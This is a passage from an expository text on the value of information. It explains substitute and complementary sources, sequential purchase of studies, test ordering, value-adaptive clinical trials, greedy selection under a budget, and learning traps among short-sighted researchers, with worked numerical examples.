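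Errors with a positive correlation can cancel too, if they differ in size. Suppose two thermometers hang in the sun and read too high, the second always by twice as much as the first. Their errors have a correlation of 1, but doubling the first reading and subtracting the second gives the true temperature. If the temperature and the first thermometer's error each have variance 1, the thermometers are worth 0.5 and 0.2 separately and 1 together. Clemen and Winkler's formula, which assumes errors of equal size, would count them as a single source. A small independent error in each thermometer removes most of the gain from combining them. If that error has variance 0.1, the pair is worth 0.70, barely more than the sum of their separate values, 0.67.

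## Choosing what to investigate, and in what order

The simplest way to choose among possible studies is to score each one by its value of information minus its cost and pay for those that score above zero. This method counts the value of substitutes twice and rejects complements. For example, if naming the true state earns £1,000,000, each of the two 70% readings discussed earlier is worth £200,000 at even odds. If each costs £150,000, both score £50,000 and the decision-maker buys both, paying £300,000 for information worth £200,000 in total. At 4 to 1 odds, each reading scores below zero at any price, although the two together are worth £26,000.

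Health economists face this problem when they calculate the value of perfect information about each uncertain parameter in a model separately and drop those with a value of zero. In *Exploring the Research Decision Space*, Griffin, Welton and Claxton (2010) also calculate joint and conditional values, as well as the sequential value of investigating one parameter and then another, with the option of abandoning the second study after seeing the first result. A parameter with a low separate value can have a high value as part of a sequence. According to an earlier conference abstract by Griffin and Claxton (2007), *Interpreting the Expected Value of Perfect Information About Parameters*, this can be true even of a parameter whose separate value is zero, so a zero value is not enough reason to drop it.

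### Paying for the second source only when it is needed

Suppose source X costs c and source Y costs d. If the decision-maker buys X first and then decides about Y, the plan is worth

V(X) − c + the average of max(0, V(Y | x) − d),

where V(Y | x) is the value of Y after the particular result x. Buying both at once is worth V(X) − c + V(Y | X) − d. The sequence is better by the money it saves after results that leave Y worth less than its price.

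Suppose the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A and each 70% reading costs £15,000. If the first reading favours A, the probability of A rises to 0.90, and a contrary second reading would only bring it back to 0.80, so the second reading is worthless. If the first reading favours B, which happens with probability 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38, the second is worth about £68,400.

| Plan | Value of information | Expected cost | Net gain |
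|---|---|---|---|
| One reading | 0 | £15,000 | −£15,000 |
| Both at once | £26,000 | £30,000 | −£4,000 |
| The second only if the first is contrary | £26,000 | £20,700 | £5,300 |

The first reading is worth its price because it shows when the second is worth buying. But if waiting for the first result costs more than £5,300, the decision-maker should name A without buying any readings.

Buying information in sequence also helps when the pieces are substitutes. At a starting probability of 0.60 and a price of £50,000 each, buying one reading brings a net gain of £50,000, and buying both at once brings £42,000. Buying the second only if the first is contrary brings £69,000.

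### Which test to do first

Suppose a building project succeeds only if it gets planning permission and the ground can bear the weight. The two conditions are independent, and each has its own test that settles it for certain. The tests cost c₁ and c₂, and the conditions fail with probabilities f₁ and f₂. If the first test shows that its condition fails, the firm drops the project and saves the cost of the second test.

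Starting with test 1 has an expected cost of c₁ + (1 − f₁)c₂. Swapping the order changes this to c₂ + (1 − f₂)c₁. Both orders lead to the same final decision, so only the cost matters, and test 1 should go first if

f₂c₁ < f₁c₂, or equivalently c₁/f₁ < c₂/f₂.

The firm should start with the test with the lower ratio of cost to probability of failure. Say the planning enquiry costs £10,000 and fails one time in ten, while the ground survey costs £40,000 and fails half the time. The ratios are £100,000 and £80,000, so the survey goes first even though it costs four times as much. The expected cost is £45,000 with the survey first and £46,000 with the enquiry first.

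The derivation assumes that the second test is worth its cost after the first has passed. If the firm would otherwise build, a test has probability f of preventing the loss from a failed project, so it is worth paying for only if that loss is greater than c/f. If a failed project would lose £90,000, a firm whose ground survey has passed should skip the planning enquiry and build.

The survey goes first whether the two tests are substitutes or complements. Suppose success earns £500,000. If failure loses £300,000, the tests are substitutes, because the survey is worth £150,000 alone and the enquiry £30,000, but the two are worth only £165,000 together. If failure loses £1,000,000, they are complements, because the survey is worth £175,000 alone and the enquiry nothing, but the two are worth £225,000 together.

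### How much stopping early gains in clinical trials

A clinical trial can also work as a sequence if its funder decides whether to pay for more patients after seeing the results so far. In *Value-adaptive clinical trial designs for efficient delivery of publicly funded trials*, Flight, Brennan and colleagues (2025) review what this would have gained in three completed British trials. ProFHER compared surgery with a sling for a broken upper arm, Big CACTUS tested computer-based speech therapy after a stroke, and HERO tested hydroxychloroquine for arthritis of the hand. For each trial, the analysts compared the original design with a design that had the most valuable fixed sample size, and with one that stops recruiting when further patients are no longer worth their cost.

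| Trial | Expected net benefit, original design | Gain from the best fixed size | Gain with sequential stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProFHER | £51.2 million | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| Big CACTUS | £102 million | 5.3% | 6.7% |
| HERO | £52.0 million | 0.01% | 0.19% |

Most of the gain in Big CACTUS came from making the trial larger. The best fixed size was 435 pairs of patients, compared with 95 in the original design, and sequential stopping added only another 1.4 percentage points. In ProFHER, stopping early cut the average size from 125 pairs to 73 and saved about £220,000. That is 15% of the trial's cost, but very little compared with the £51.2 million of net benefit across all the patients the treatment decision affects.

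These are simulations from past data, and they leave out any extra cost of analysing results more often. Stopping early is also possible only if outcomes arrive while the trial is still recruiting. A trial that recruits all its patients in one year and follows them for two will have no outcomes to analyse until recruitment is over.

### Spending a fixed budget

With 40 possible studies and money for 20, there are about 138 billion combinations. A common shortcut is to choose one study at a time, always adding the one with the greatest extra value given those already chosen. This avoids counting the same information twice.

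The rule works reasonably well for substitutes. Suppose the budget allows k sources, and compare the current selection with the best possible set of k. Adding that set to the selection would at least close the gap in value. A substitute adds no more after the others than it would if added now, so at least one source in the set must close at least 1/k of the gap by itself. Each step therefore leaves at most 1 − 1/k of the gap, and k steps leave at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%. The rule thus achieves at least 63% of the best attainable value, and at least 75% if k is two. Chen and Waggoner use this result to show that good selections of substitutes can be found efficiently, even when sources have different prices, though that case needs a more elaborate rule. They also show that no efficient method can guarantee more than 63% for substitutes in general.

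Their measure of value is the whole expected payoff, including what the decision-maker would earn with no information. On that measure, a guarantee of 63% can be met without learning anything. Someone who names A at 4 to 1 odds already expects 0.8, which is more than 63% of the 1 they would expect with perfect information. But the argument about the gap also holds when value is counted from the payoff with no information, so the rule also secures 63% of the best attainable improvement over that payoff.

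Chen and Waggoner prove that when sources are complements, no efficient method can guarantee any positive fraction of the best value. In their example, only one selection within the budget has any value. Larger selections also have value, but it depends only on their size, so it doesn't help identify which sources matter. Finding the good selection therefore requires trying a huge number of combinations. This can be true even when the sources are independent coin tosses.

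These are worst cases. *Designing Independent Variation* (2026), a study of how to choose units for price experiments, tested the step-by-step rule on 18 simulated problems with 14 candidates each. On average, the rule reached 89.7% of the best attainable information. It fell below 63% in one problem, which was possible because the guarantee did not cover that measure of information.

If a decision-maker can see each result before choosing the next source, the same guarantee requires more than sources that are substitutes on average. It requires that no particular result raise the value of another source. For example, at a starting probability of 0.63, a reading that is 70% accurate is worth 0.070. A second reading is worth 0.122 if the first was contrary and nothing if the first was favourable. Its average value is 0.055, so the readings are substitutes on average, but they fail the stricter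 condition because a contrary result raises the value of the second reading. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, prove a similar bound for choosing measurements one at a time, again by assuming diminishing returns.

### Measuring a few things properly

At 4 to 1 odds, someone following the step-by-step rule never buys a 70% reading, because the first one adds no value. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, studied this difficulty in choosing the best of several alternatives from noisy measurements. Their remedy, summarised in *Additional readings on optimal learning and the knowledge gradient*, is to consider measurements in blocks and look for the block with the highest average value per measurement. If more independent readings were for sale at 4 to 1 odds, the average value per reading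 would be £13,000 for a block of two, £15,700 for three, £16,200 for five and £15,400 for six. At £15,000 each, five readings bought together would give a net gain of about £6,000.

Frazier and Powell also found that when there are many identical alternatives, it is often better to ignore some of them than to spread the measurements equally. Suppose a firm must pick one of 50 designs and can make 50 measurements. The quality of each design is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each measurement has an error with standard deviation 4. Measuring a design n times then changes its estimated quality by a random amount with standard deviation √(n/(n + 16)). The firm picks the design with the highest estimate.

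| Designs measured | Measurements of each | Expected quality of the chosen design |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 0.55 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.72 |

The firm does best here by ignoring 40 designs, even though it has no reason to think them worse than the others. One measurement of each design is so noisy that the highest estimate mostly reflects luck. If the firm measures fewer designs more times each, it has less choice but can tell them apart. This helps only up to a point, because once each design has been measured enough, further measurements add less and less value.

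The benefit of concentrating the budget depends on the goal. *Designing Independent Variation* reports that in the price experiments, which aimed to gather information rather than pick a winner, concentrating gained up to 19.9% when the units differed but less than 0.5% when they were alike.

### When each researcher chooses only the next study

Complements are especially easy to neglect when different people choose the studies. Liang and Mu (2020), in *Complementary Information and Learning Traps*, model a line of researchers who all want to estimate the same quantity, ω. Each runs one study, chosen to reduce the uncertainty about ω as much as possible straight away, and publishes the result. Their example has three kinds of study, each with an independent random error of variance 1:

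- a sensitive measurement, which reports 3ω + b, where b is an unknown bias that is the same every time;
- a calibration study, which reports b;
- a plain measurement, which reports ω.

For example, ω could be the dopamine level in patients with Parkinson's disease, and b could be the effect of other brain chemicals on a sensor.

Let v be the variance of b, and suppose b is independent of ω. Dividing the sensitive measurement by 3 gives an estimate of ω with an error variance of (v + 1)/9. The plain measurement has an error variance of 1, so it is better if v is greater than 8. On its own, the calibration study gives no information about ω. The first researcher therefore runs a plain measurement, which leaves the bias as uncertain as before. Every later researcher faces the same comparison and makes the same choice.

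Subtracting a calibration result from a sensitive measurement leaves 3ω plus an error of variance 2, which gives an estimate of ω with error variance 2/9, compared with 1/2 from two plain measurements. Alternating between sensitive measurements and calibration would therefore make long-run learning 2.25 times as fast as using plain measurements alone. A single calibration study would get everyone out of the trap, because it would reduce the variance of b to below 1, however large it was before. No researcher runs one, because only later researchers would benefit.

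Liang and Mu give a condition that rules out such traps. It concerns the sets of studies that would reveal ω if repeated forever, but wouldn't if any kind of study were dropped. If every such set contains as many kinds of study as there are unknowns (ω and all the biases), researchers can't learn ω without also learning every bias, and their short-sighted choices eventually become efficient whatever their starting beliefs. The condition fails in the example because there are two unknowns, but repeating the plain measurement is enough to reveal ω. Adding the bias b to the plain measurement would make the condition hold. This would make the study worse, but researchers would then have to learn about the bias, and would learn faster in the long run.

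Making every study more precise does not remove the trap, and in the example it makes the trap occur at more values of v. If each study had four times as many observations, researchers would avoid the sensitive measurement whenever v was above 2 instead of 8, because extra observations reduce random error but not the bias. Two other remedies do work. The first is to judge researchers on several studies together. In the example, a researcher choosing two at once would pick a sensitive measurement and a calibration study, although in other cases the number needed can be much larger. The second is for a funder to pay for precise studies of the biases that affect the best set of sources. The funder must then know which set is best or pay for studies of every bias. Liang and Mu compare the first remedy to awarding tenure for a body of work and the second to public funding of basic and methodological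 research.

If ω is fixed, researchers in a trap still learn it eventually, so their average loss shrinks to zero over a very long period, but if ω and the biases drift, the loss persists and can be large. The model assumes normal distributions, equally costly studies and full publication. It also assumes that researchers know from the start how each kind of study depends on each bias. It therefore explains why people might leave a known bias uninvestigated, but it does not cover a bias that nobody suspects.
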